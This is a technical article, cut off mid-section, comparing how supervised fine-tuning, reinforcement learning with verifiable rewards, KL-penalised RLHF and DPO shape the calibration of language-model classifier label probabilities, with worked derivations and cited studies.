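# Calibration of classifier probabilities from reinforcement-trained and supervised language models

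## What calibration means and which models are compared

A language model can classify a text by assigning a probability to each label in a fixed set that the user supplies. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model assigns labels a probability of 80%, about 80% of those labels are correct. A model's calibration depends a good deal on its training. Supervised training, which uses examples with known correct labels, pushes label probabilities towards observed frequencies. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers tends to push them towards 0 or 1, though other rewards can keep them calibrated.

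Calibration is a property of a collection of cases. A moderation model that labels messages safe or unsafe might give one message a label probability of 0.8 for "unsafe", but the outcome for that message alone can't show whether 0.8 was a good number. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives a similar example with a probability of 0.7: a single outcome always leaves an error of 0.3 or 0.7, yet ten items at 0.7 show perfect calibration if seven are right. Weather forecasters knew this long before machine learning. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated percentage. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, which is 53%, so those forecasts were a little low.

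### The definitions

Write $X$ for the message, $Y=1$ if it really is unsafe, and $p(X)$ for the label probability that the model gives "unsafe". The model is calibrated in the binary sense if

$$P(Y=1 \mid p(X)=s)=s \quad \text{for every } s.$$

With more than two labels the model returns a whole vector of probabilities, $S=(S_1,\dots,S_K)$, and there are several things one might ask of it. Confidence calibration concerns only the label that the model chose. Call that label $\hat Y$ and its probability $S_{\hat Y}$ the model's confidence; then the condition is

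$$P(Y=\hat Y \mid S_{\hat Y}=\alpha)=\alpha \quad \text{for every } \alpha.$$

According to Lane, this is the most common version, and it is the only one available when a system reports just its top label. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its share of correct answers.

Class-wise calibration applies the binary condition to every class separately:

$$P(Y=k \mid S_k=s)=s \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } s.$$

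Multiclass calibration is stricter still because it conditions on the entire vector, requiring $P(Y=k \mid S=\mathbf{s})=s_k$ for every $k$. It is hard to check because few cases share the same vector.

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) points out that the binary, class-wise and confidence versions all compare an event's stated probability with its frequency. The choice of event matters even with only two labels. Confidence calibration is not equivalent to the other two in that case, although Silva Filho and colleagues say it is. Suppose the moderation model labels 100 messages unsafe and 100 safe, always with confidence 0.8, and is right about 70 of the first group and 90 of the second. Its overconfidence on the unsafe label and underconfidence on the safe label cancel, so the chosen label is right 160 times out of 200 and the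 model is confidence-calibrated. Yet messages with an "unsafe" probability of 0.8 are unsafe 70% of the time, and those with an "unsafe" probability of 0.2 are unsafe 10% of the time.

With three labels, a classifier can be class-wise calibrated but not confidence-calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases on which a classifier is class-wise calibrated, yet 20 of its answers have a confidence of 0.4 and only 7 of those 20 (35%) are right.

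All these formulas contain a frequency over some population of cases, so *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) includes the data distribution in its definition. In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) applies this point to Jev, a hosted general-purpose classifier from the company TypeSafe AI. Two companies may define spam identically but receive different mail. Jev returns the same probability to both for the same email, so its probabilities may be calibrated for one company and miscalibrated for the other. Molas's title somewhat overstates the argument, because a model with exactly the right probability for each message would stay calibrated when the mix of messages changed. It would become miscalibrated only if a given kind of message became more or less likely to be spam. Still, a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the data.

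### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Suppose 10% of all messages are unsafe, and a forecaster gives every message a 0.1 probability of being unsafe. This forecaster is calibrated. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves this by noting that every case receives the same prediction, so the group with that prediction is the entire population and its frequency is the base rate. With a cut-off at 0.5, the forecaster passes every message, so it is 90% accurate but catches no unsafe messages.

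AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks unsafe messages above safe ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe message receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster can't rank messages, so it scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a simulation of such a predictor, where the task was to tell right answers from wrong ones. The predictor had no measured calibration error, but its AUROC was at chance level and its Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome) was 0.25, the same as always answering 0.5.

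The constant forecaster lacks sharpness, also called refinement, because its predictions carry no information about individual cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated. Vendors sometimes conflate sharpness with calibration. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), argues that a model which is right 95% of the time cannot automate a task if it gives no sign of when it is wrong. That is true, but such a model would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 0.95 to every answer, and it would still give no sign of which answers were wrong.

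A model can also rank well without being calibrated. If it gives every unsafe message 0.4 and every safe one 0.3, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its probabilities are badly off because every message at 0.4 is unsafe. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves that order, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains.

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They ran Jev on 116 prompts, some of which were prompt injections, texts that try to override an AI system's instructions. Jev's AUROC was 0.982. At a cut-off of 0.5 it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the injections. These figures imply that even a missed injection scored higher than a harmless prompt about 96% of the time. So there was a range below 0.5 in which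 nearly everything was an injection, and the probabilities there were much too low.

### Why the number itself matters

If a classifier ranks examples well, a user can choose a sensible cut-off without calibrated probabilities, but needs labelled data to find it. Calibrated probabilities make this search unnecessary, because the cut-off then follows from how serious each type of error is.

Say that a missed unsafe message costs nine times as much as a false alarm. For a message that is unsafe with probability $p$, flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\times 1$ and passing has an expected cost of $p\times 9$. Flagging is cheaper when $1-p<9p$, that is, when $p>0.1$. In general the threshold is

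$$\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}=\frac{1}{1+9}=0.1.$$

The moderator should therefore flag a message even when the model labels it safe with a confidence of 0.85. Confidence calibration is not enough for such a task, partly because the decision depends on having an accurate probability of "unsafe" around 0.1, whichever label the model considers more likely.

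The rule is right only if 10% of the messages given a probability of 0.1 are unsafe. Suppose the model gives 1,000 messages an "unsafe" probability of 0.02. If that number is correct, 20 of them are unsafe, and passing them all costs 180 units, while flagging them all costs 980. If 150 are unsafe, passing them all costs 1,350 and flagging them all costs 850, but the rule still passes every one. A model that gave these messages 0.15 and kept all messages in the same order would have an identical AUROC, but the rule would then flag these messages, which is the lower-cost action.

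Simeone states that acting on a calibrated predictor's probabilities as if they were the true ones gives the best average result possible from those predictions alone. If the costs change, the user can adjust the threshold without collecting new data. For example, if a false alarm becomes three times as expensive, the threshold moves to 3/12, or 0.25.

Without calibration, the user needs labelled examples to choose a decision threshold. Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on a set of unfair clauses in terms of service. Choosing thresholds on 1,000 separate examples raised its micro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.75. Miscalibration may not explain all of that gain, because the threshold that maximises F1 is at or below 0.5 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

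### Logits, softmax and label tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Classification needs only one token per label. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) sets up content moderation this way, with the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe", and takes the probability of the model's final label token as its confidence. Because the vocabulary contains thousands of other tokens, users commonly restrict the softmax to the permitted labels. *Jevidence* (2026) describes this restriction as one of two ways to make a language model classify. The other is to train the model further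 as a classifier, which *Jevidence* does with a separate output layer.

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the labels' logits. A gap of 1.39 gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and doubling the gap raises the 0.8 to 0.94. Doubling the gap for every message changes calibration but not accuracy or AUROC, because each message keeps the same chosen label and the messages stay in the same order when ranked by probability.

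### How training produces the probabilities

**Pretraining** raises the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. It does this by minimising log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. A pretrained model's probability for "Unsafe" thus estimates how often that word would follow in text like the prompt. In their review of earlier work, Deußer and colleagues report that pretrained models can be reasonably well calibrated, and that later training on instructions and human feedback tends to worsen their calibration.

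**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues training with the same loss on a smaller set of prompts paired with correct outputs. For a classifier, the correct output can be a single label token $\hat c$, and the loss for input $x$ is then $-\log p(\hat c\mid x)$. For a general assistant, the outputs are typically whole demonstration answers.

In **reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)**, developers train a reward model to predict people's choices between outputs. The language model then generates outputs, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that the reward model scores highly. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can shift the language model's probabilities.

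**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** also trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, but without a separate reward model or fresh samples. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. DPO's objective is derived from that of RLHF, but in practice it runs much like supervised training on a fixed dataset, so it is best to list it by name when sorting models into "reinforcement" and "supervised".

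**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the reward model with a checker. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists programs, proof checkers and reference answers as the usual checkers. In Yaldiz and colleagues' moderation task, the reward is 1 if the label token matches the true label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the token's probability. They train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for one prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. If six of eight outputs are correct, each correct one scores about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The outputs usually include a reasoning trace, which the model writes before its label, and the update also changes the probabilities of the tokens in the trace.

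### Two comparisons that people often mix

Whether a model had supervised or reinforcement training is a separate question from whether it is a specialised classifier or a general model that a user prompts for a label. Discussions of this subject tend to confuse the two by contrasting "a classifier" with "an RL model", as if a model could not be both.

Either kind of training can produce a specialised classifier. Yaldiz and colleagues trained two classifiers from each of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, one by SFT and one by GRPO, using the same 500 labelled examples from a moderation dataset. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a purely supervised design for models that make decisions for a single organisation, such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a letter from a court. They train these models with proper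 scoring rules, which give the best expected score when the reported probability is the true one. Speed and cost are a large part of the appeal of such models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts their response time at 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a general language model.

Most general chat models, on the other hand, have been trained with reinforcement learning. Almeida describes existing language models as the products of RLHF and RLVR. Jev is harder to categorize. It is general and, by TypeSafe's account, reinforcement-trained, but the company built it only to return label probabilities, and the stated aim of its training was calibration. Antunes and colleagues point out that TypeSafe has not published the method.

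Much of the evidence cited against reinforcement learning concerns prompted general models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), for example, cites several earlier studies as finding that language models prompted to act as judges are badly overconfident when a user reads their probabilities off the softmax. Such a judge differs from a supervised classifier in more than its training algorithm. It may never have been trained on a labelled example of the task, it has no information about the base rate unless the prompt supplies it, and its probabilities shift with the wording of the prompt. Any of these differences could cause a gap in calibration between the two. A pretrained model from the same family, before any reinforcement learning, is a better comparison for the judge, provided that both get the same prompt and the same labels.

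## What each training objective does to a label probability

A model trained with log loss and one trained with a reward for correct answers can assign the same label to every input but give that label very different probabilities, because the two objectives have different optima. An example with two labels and one group of messages is enough to show this.

### Log loss and a 0/1 reward on a single label

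Suppose the moderation model cannot tell the messages in a group apart, so it gives all of them the same probability $p$ of being unsafe. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of these messages that are unsafe. If $z$ is the logit of "Unsafe" minus the logit of "Safe", then $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$.

SFT minimises log loss. The average loss over the group and its slope are

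$$L=-\eta\log p-(1-\eta)\log(1-p),\qquad \frac{dL}{dz}=p-\eta .$$

Gradient descent raises $p$ when it is below $\eta$ and lowers it when it is above, so $p$ converges to $\eta$, where the model is calibrated on this group.

In RLVR the model samples a label, choosing "Unsafe" with probability $p$, and earns 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward and its slope are

$$R=\eta p+(1-\eta)(1-p),\qquad \frac{dR}{dz}=(2\eta-1)\,p(1-p).$$

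Since $p(1-p)$ is always positive, the direction of training depends only on whether $\eta$ is above or below one half. For example, training moves $p$ towards 1 if 51% of the messages are unsafe, and towards 0 if 49% are.

Suppose 70 of 100 messages are unsafe ($\eta=0.7$) and the model already has $p=0.7$. Under SFT, each unsafe message pushes $z$ up by $1-p=0.3$ and each safe one pushes it down by $p=0.7$. These pushes total 21 in each direction and cancel. Under the 0/1 reward, a message has an effect only if the model samples its true label, which happens for about 49 of the unsafe messages and 9 of the safe ones. The upward push is then 14.7 and the downward push 6.3. The model samples the more common label more often, so it earns more reward for that label. The ratio between the two pushes is 7 to 3 for any value of $p$.

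If both models output their more probable label, both classify the whole group as unsafe and are right 70% of the time. Comparing their accuracy would not show that one assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.7 and the other a probability near 1.

The 0/1 reward is in effect a score for the probability $p$, and an improper one. Its expected value is a straight line in $p$, so the best value lies at an end of the interval and not at the true probability. For $\eta=0.7$:

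| Probability $p$ of "unsafe" | Expected 0/1 reward (higher is better) | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

*SanSi* (2026), which presents a decision model trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning, says that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Antunes and colleagues also expect it to cause overconfidence. Both show that subtracting the stated probability from the reward makes it a proper score.

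Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a more general form of the conflict in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. If a model is overconfident and its more confident outputs are more often right, the step that raises expected accuracy makes calibration worse. With two labels and $\eta$ above one half, both objectives raise $p$ until it reaches $\eta$, where the conflict begins. However, the theorem is about the accuracy of sampled outputs. If a user always takes the more probable label, their accuracy stays the same when $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.7.

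Real training stops before $p$ reaches 1, and the value of $p$ at that point depends on $\eta$. The slope contains the factor $2\eta-1$, which is 0.2 for a group that is 60% unsafe and 0.8 for one that is 90% unsafe. If both groups start at $p=0.5$ and follow the exact gradient independently, the 90% group is at 0.99 by the time the 60% group reaches 0.94. Both probabilities are too high but still in the right order, so a model can become badly overconfident and keep much of its AUROC for the labels.

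### The same reward under different algorithms

The derivation so far applies to REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that other algorithms with the same 0/1 reward maximise the average over questions of a different function $h(t)$, where $t$ is the probability of a correct answer. The function is $h(t)=t$ for REINFORCE and close to $\arcsin\sqrt t$ for GRPO. For rejection sampling, where the developer samples answers and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones, it is close to $\log t$.

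The group of messages then has the objective $\eta\,h(p)+(1-\eta)\,h(1-p)$. When $h$ is the logarithm, this is negative log loss, and training converges to $p=\eta$. A developer who samples labels for each message until the correct one appears, and then trains on it, gets the same result because every message contributes its true label once, as in SFT.

GRPO lacks this property. Because $\arcsin\sqrt p$ and $\arcsin\sqrt{1-p}$ add up to a constant, its objective reduces to $(2\eta-1)\arcsin\sqrt p$ plus a constant, and $p$ again goes to 0 or 1. It also slows down less on the way than under REINFORCE, whose gradient shrinks by a factor of 25 between $p=0.5$ and $p=0.99$. Over the same range, the GRPO gradient shrinks by a factor of 5 with very large groups. With groups of eight the factor is about 18, because most groups at $p=0.99$ have identical rewards and produce no update.

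### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the starting model $\pi_0$. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Write $\eta(y)$ for the share of the group for which label $y$ is right, so that $\eta(\text{unsafe})=\eta$ and $\eta(\text{safe})=1-\eta$. Training then maximises

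$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\eta(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof for rewards in general. The objective equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

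For two labels the formula becomes simple in logits, where $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\operatorname{logit}(\pi_0)+\frac{2\eta-1}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model is calibrated on the group, with $\pi_0=\eta=0.7$. Its odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. With $\beta=1$, the penalised optimum multiplies these odds by $e^{0.4}=1.49$, which gives a probability of 0.78. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{4}=54.6$ and the probability is 0.99. The penalty limits overconfidence but does not prevent it. A calibrated starting model stays calibrated only if $\eta=0.5$ or the penalty is so strong that the model learns nothing.

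The penalised optimum preserves the order of groups on which the starting model was calibrated. With $\beta=0.1$, a group at 0.6 moves to 0.92 and a group at 0.9 moves to 0.99996. Near the middle of the scale, the added term is almost proportional to the starting logit, so the effect is close to multiplying every logit by $1+1/(2\beta)$. Dividing all logits by one fitted number would largely undo this, but the approximation fails for probabilities close to 0 or 1.

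The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the starting model. Dymetman considers the case in which each output is definitely right or wrong, and calculates the $\beta$ that makes 90% of the trained model's outputs correct. It is 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, 0.45 if it is right half the time, and infinite if it is already right 90% of the time. Dymetman also notes that some recent work drops the penalty, which removes the only term in the objective that keeps the label probability away from 0 or 1.

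When a model writes a reasoning trace before its label, many different texts can end in the correct label, and all of them receive a reward of 1. Dymetman shows that the unpenalised objective then has infinitely many optima. A model that always writes the same correct text scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all correct texts. Ma and colleagues state that every optimum puts all its probability on a single output, but their proof does not establish this. It relies on a linear objective reaching its maximum at some corner of the set of distributions, and any mixture of equally good corners is just as good. The disagreement hardly matters for the label, since all these optima give the correct label a total probability of 1.

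As the KL penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model restricted to its correct outputs. The filtered model would keep all the variety of the correct texts, but real networks may be unable to represent it. Dymetman's toy example has 27 possible sequences of three tokens, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are correct. The trained model predicts each token from only the previous one, so it cannot check this rule directly. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one sequence. Other models of the same restricted kind came much closer to the filtered model, but the objective did not select them.

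Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on a 2024 competition. Its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Mathematics problems have many acceptable solutions and no fixed set of labels, so the result supports the general tendency more than the exact formulas.

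### Saying "yes" and being right about "yes"

The softmax probability of "Yes" is the probability that the model will say "Yes". Training determines whether it is also the probability that yes is correct. If the evidence makes yes 80% likely and the model must answer yes or no, the most helpful policy is to say yes every time, because answering no 20% of the time would make it wrong more often. Under that policy, the softmax probability of "Yes" is 100%, even though yes is only 80% likely to be correct.

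In a pretrained model, the probability of outputting a label and the probability that the label is correct tend to coincide, at least where the training text contains correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the softmax describes a policy for answering. A good policy should give extreme values on a forced choice, so an extreme value is not by itself evidence that training has taught the model to deceive, or that the model has lost or kept its information about the question. At the unpenalised optimum, a group of examples that is 60% unsafe and one that is 90% unsafe both get a probability of 1 for "unsafe", so the two groups can't be distinguished by that probability.

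Even if this argument is right, the training is open to objection. People read label probabilities as statements about the world, and a proper scoring rule on factual questions would directly reward the model for matching a label's probability to the probability that the label is correct. The argument is also weaker where hedging is allowed. If the model can answer "probably yes", the best policy depends on how the reward treats hedges, and a reward learned from human ratings may not treat them sensibly.

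A confidence that the model writes out as a number is separate from its label probability. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) classifies reward schemes by whether they favour stated confidence that is too high or too low. A correctness-only reward favours neither, because a number written after the answer does not affect the reward. This is consistent with the derivation above, which concerns the probability of a label token. That probability does affect how often the model earns the reward. A correctness-only reward therefore does not push the stated number towards exaggeration or accuracy, though the number could still drift as a side effect of other changes.

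### Preferences as the reward

To apply DPO to the group of messages, pair the two labels for each message and mark the true one as preferred. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, write the DPO loss in terms of how far each output's probability has moved relative to the starting model. For two labels that comes down to the change in the logit gap, $z-z_0$, and the loss on an unsafe message is $-\log\sigma(\beta(z-z_0))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Averaged over the group, this is ordinary log loss with $\sigma(\beta(z-z_0))$ in the place of $p$. It is lowest when that quantity equals $\eta$, so

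$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\operatorname{logit}(\pi_0)+\frac{\operatorname{logit}(\eta)}{\beta}.$$

DPO therefore has an optimum between 0 and 1, unlike the unpenalised 0/1 reward. But it matches a function of the model's change from its starting point to the frequency $\eta$, so the label probability itself can end up almost anywhere. With $\pi_0=\eta=0.7$, the label probability is 0.84 for $\beta=1$ and 0.9999 for $\beta=0.1$. With a starting model that gives both labels equal probability ($\pi_0=0.5$) and $\beta=1$, it is exactly 0.7.

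Xie and colleagues also say that DPO fits preference probabilities, not output probabilities. They conclude that DPO pushes models towards overconfidence. This follows if the starting model is calibrated, but the last case shows that it does not hold for every starting model and $\beta$.

RLHF gives the same label probability as DPO if its reward model is fitted to the same pairs. The standard loss for a reward model $R$ is $-\log\sigma(R(\text{preferred})-R(\text{rejected}))$. On this group, the loss is lowest when the rewards of the two labels differ by $\operatorname{logit}(\eta)$. Substituting that difference into the KL-penalised optimum gives the DPO formula. At $\eta=0.7$ the difference is 0.85, compared with 0.4 for the 0/1 reward, so at equal $\beta$ the preference reward moves the label probability further.

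Both formulas include the starting model's logit as a term in the sum, however good the preference data are. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes a bias in standard RLHF to the KL penalty, calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and proposes replacing the penalty with a preference-matching regulariser. In a simple case of matching, the optimum of the formula above reproduces the preference frequencies when the reference is uniform and $\beta=1$.

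All of this assumes that people prefer an answer exactly when it is correct. For general chat models, the preferences also cover tone, including how sure the answer sounds. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is marked as better. They attached a random confidence score to each response, 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low, along with a prompt explaining the scale. They then compared two copies of the same response that differed only in the confidence score.

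ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO training, preferred the high-confidence copy of a good response to the low-confidence copy by 2,884 to 89. It also preferred the high-confidence copy of rejected responses, by 2,598 to 374. Only the first preference might be defensible, since good responses deserve confidence. When Leng and colleagues gave the worse response a high confidence score and the better one a low score, ArmoRM chose the worse response in 1,754 of 2,952 cases, compared with 231 of 2,968 without any scores.

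The bias was milder in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO-trained model that can itself serve as a reward model. It picked the high-confidence copy about 60% of the time for good and bad responses alike, and still mostly picked the better response when the scores were reversed.

Leng and colleagues compared two supervised models with counterparts trained on such preferences, one with PPO and one with DPO. They asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer to a set of common-sense questions. The supervised models' scores covered a broad range, while the preference-trained models gave mostly high scores, as expected. So a preference reward can directly bias a written confidence, which a correctness-only reward cannot.

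Leng and colleagues propose two fixes. PPO-M retrains the reward model to give higher scores to high stated confidence on preferred responses and to low stated confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C keeps the reward model unchanged and adds a term to the reward, $w(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward of the response without its confidence score, $\Delta$ is a running average of past rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Both lowered calibration error in their experiments, but neither is a proper scoring rule. Because its added term is linear in $s$, PPO-C corrects the direction of the bias but still rewards exaggeration. The best confidence to state is 1 for a response expected to earn more than the average and 0 for any other.

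### When log loss does give calibration

The result $p=\eta$ for supervised training assumes that the model can set $p$ freely for each group and that $\eta$ is the same in new data as in the training data, but either assumption can be false.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the first failure with logistic regression, which is trained on log loss. Half of the cases are negative, with one feature $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half are positive, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. Every case below −1 is negative, every case above 1 is positive, and exactly half of those in between are positive. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its probabilities vary across the middle band, where the true frequency is 0.5 throughout. Giving every case 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated,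 but training moves away from that solution because the S-curve has a lower log loss.

They then identify the condition under which a proper loss does deliver calibration. A predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function $\kappa$ applied to its outputs lowers the expected loss:

$$\mathbb E[\ell(y,f(x))]\le \mathbb E[\ell(y,\kappa(f(x)))]\quad\text{for every }\kappa .$$

This holds for any strictly proper loss $\ell$, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. If the predictor is calibrated, the outcome has probability $v$ among the cases with output $v$, so changing that output to any other value would raise the expected loss. If it is not calibrated, some output differs from the observed frequency of the outcome in those cases, and replacing it with that frequency lowers the loss. For example, if a model outputs 0.8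 where the true probability is 0.7, changing the output to 0.7 reduces the average log loss on those cases from 0.639 to 0.611. The Brier score falls by the squared gap, 0.01.

The condition is much weaker than finding the best possible predictor. A model may be far from the lowest achievable loss and still be calibrated, as long as no relabelling of its own outputs would help. But "every function" is too much to ask of a neural network, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gentle adjustments, in which the size of the correction cannot change faster than the output itself. For squared loss they show that

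$$\text{(smooth calibration error)}^2\le \text{largest loss reduction from a gentle adjustment}.$$

Smooth calibration error measures the average difference between outcomes and predictions, using weights that change gradually with the prediction. If no similarly gradual adjustment to the predictions can reduce the squared loss by more than 0.0001, this error is at most 0.01. Conversely, if a predictor is nearly calibrated, such adjustments can reduce its loss only slightly.

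Deep networks plausibly meet the condition because a few additional layers can compute a gentle adjustment, so further training would probably find any such adjustment that lowered the loss. Logistic regression has no such layers. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning a whole language model should be safer for calibration than fitting a linear output to frozen features, though Błasiok and colleagues present their account of deep networks as a heuristic, not a theorem.

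The condition also explains why a reward-trained model is miscalibrated. If the model outputs $p=0.99$ where $\eta=0.7$, lowering the output to 0.7 would cut the expected log loss from 1.39 to 0.61. This easy adjustment would also reduce the expected 0/1 reward from 0.70 to 0.58, so reinforcement training does not produce it.

The theorem concerns the loss on new data, whereas training minimises the loss on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues use this gap to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss was little evidence of a low test loss. Models trained on massive datasets are much less able to fit their training data this closely.

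Supervised classifiers are at risk of overfitting because they often learn from few examples. In the two-label derivation, a memorised message forms its own group, with $\eta$ equal to 1 or 0. If the message is unsafe, log loss pushes $z$ up with strength $1-p$ and the 0/1 reward with strength $p(1-p)$, which are practically equal as $p$ approaches 1. The contrast between supervised and reinforcement training therefore disappears on memorised examples, and repeated passes over a few hundred messages can leave an SFT model as overconfident on new messages as a model trained for reward.

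SFT can also produce the wrong probabilities when the mix of labels in the training set differs from that in real use. Xie and colleagues argue for SFT on the condition that the training data represent the task. Suppose a developer trains on equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages, and SFT settles on a 0.7 probability of "unsafe" for some group of messages. If only 10% of real traffic is unsafe, and the two classes are otherwise unchanged, the odds for that group fall from 7/3 to 7/27, so the correct probability is about 0.21. More training on the balanced set would not correct the error.

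### From label tokens to meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the condition to answers that can be phrased in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the fraction in the largest group as the model's confidence. They prove that this confidence is calibrated exactly when a certain family of adjustments cannot lower the model's log loss. A typical adjustment reduces the probability of every phrasing of the most common answer whenever the model's confidence in that answer is 70%. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, this adjustment lowers the loss.

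To make the adjustment, a model has to shift probability starting with its first token, before it has written the answer. It therefore needs an internal estimate of which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that pretrained models will be calibrated if they can easily form this estimate. The equivalence between calibration and the absence of useful adjustments is a theorem. But they assume that pretraining finds all the easily learned adjustments, and they have only partial proofs that these particular adjustments are easy to learn.

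The tests of the prediction covered four datasets and models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters from several families. Each model came in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version, and answered in a single word, in a full sentence or after a reasoning trace. Only the pretrained models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. The pretrained models lost their calibration when they wrote a reasoning trace first, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause of miscalibration.

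The theory predicts that instruction-tuned models need not be calibrated, because their last stage of training did not minimise log loss on the data, but it does not predict whether they will be overconfident or underconfident. The derivation for the 0/1 reward does predict the direction of miscalibration, and it fits a pattern that Xie and colleagues found in several open models. Confidence stayed near zero where accuracy was low, then jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a threshold. But those models had gone through several stages of training, so we cannot conclude from the pattern alone that the reward produced it.

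## Reading a label probability off each model

A readout is a procedure for extracting the label probability from a model. Two readouts can give very different numbers for the same model and message, so any measurement of calibration applies to a model and a readout together. The readouts below range from one that needs the model's weights to one that needs only its text output.

### Classification heads

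A classification head is an output layer with one output per label. The network turns the message into a vector $h$, and the head computes

$$p_k=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}}.$$

A classification head takes one pass over the message and generates no text, so it uses the least compute of the readouts. It assigns all the probability to the listed labels. The wording and order of the labels make no difference, because each label is only a row of weights.

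To learn $w_k$ and $b_k$, the developer needs labelled examples and access to the model's weights. The label set is fixed during training, so a head for "safe" and "unsafe" has no output for "spam" until someone retrains it. A head can also overfit when there are few examples.

Users of a hosted classifier such as Jev receive finished label probabilities. They cannot choose the readout and have to trust the company's computation.

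### Label tokens

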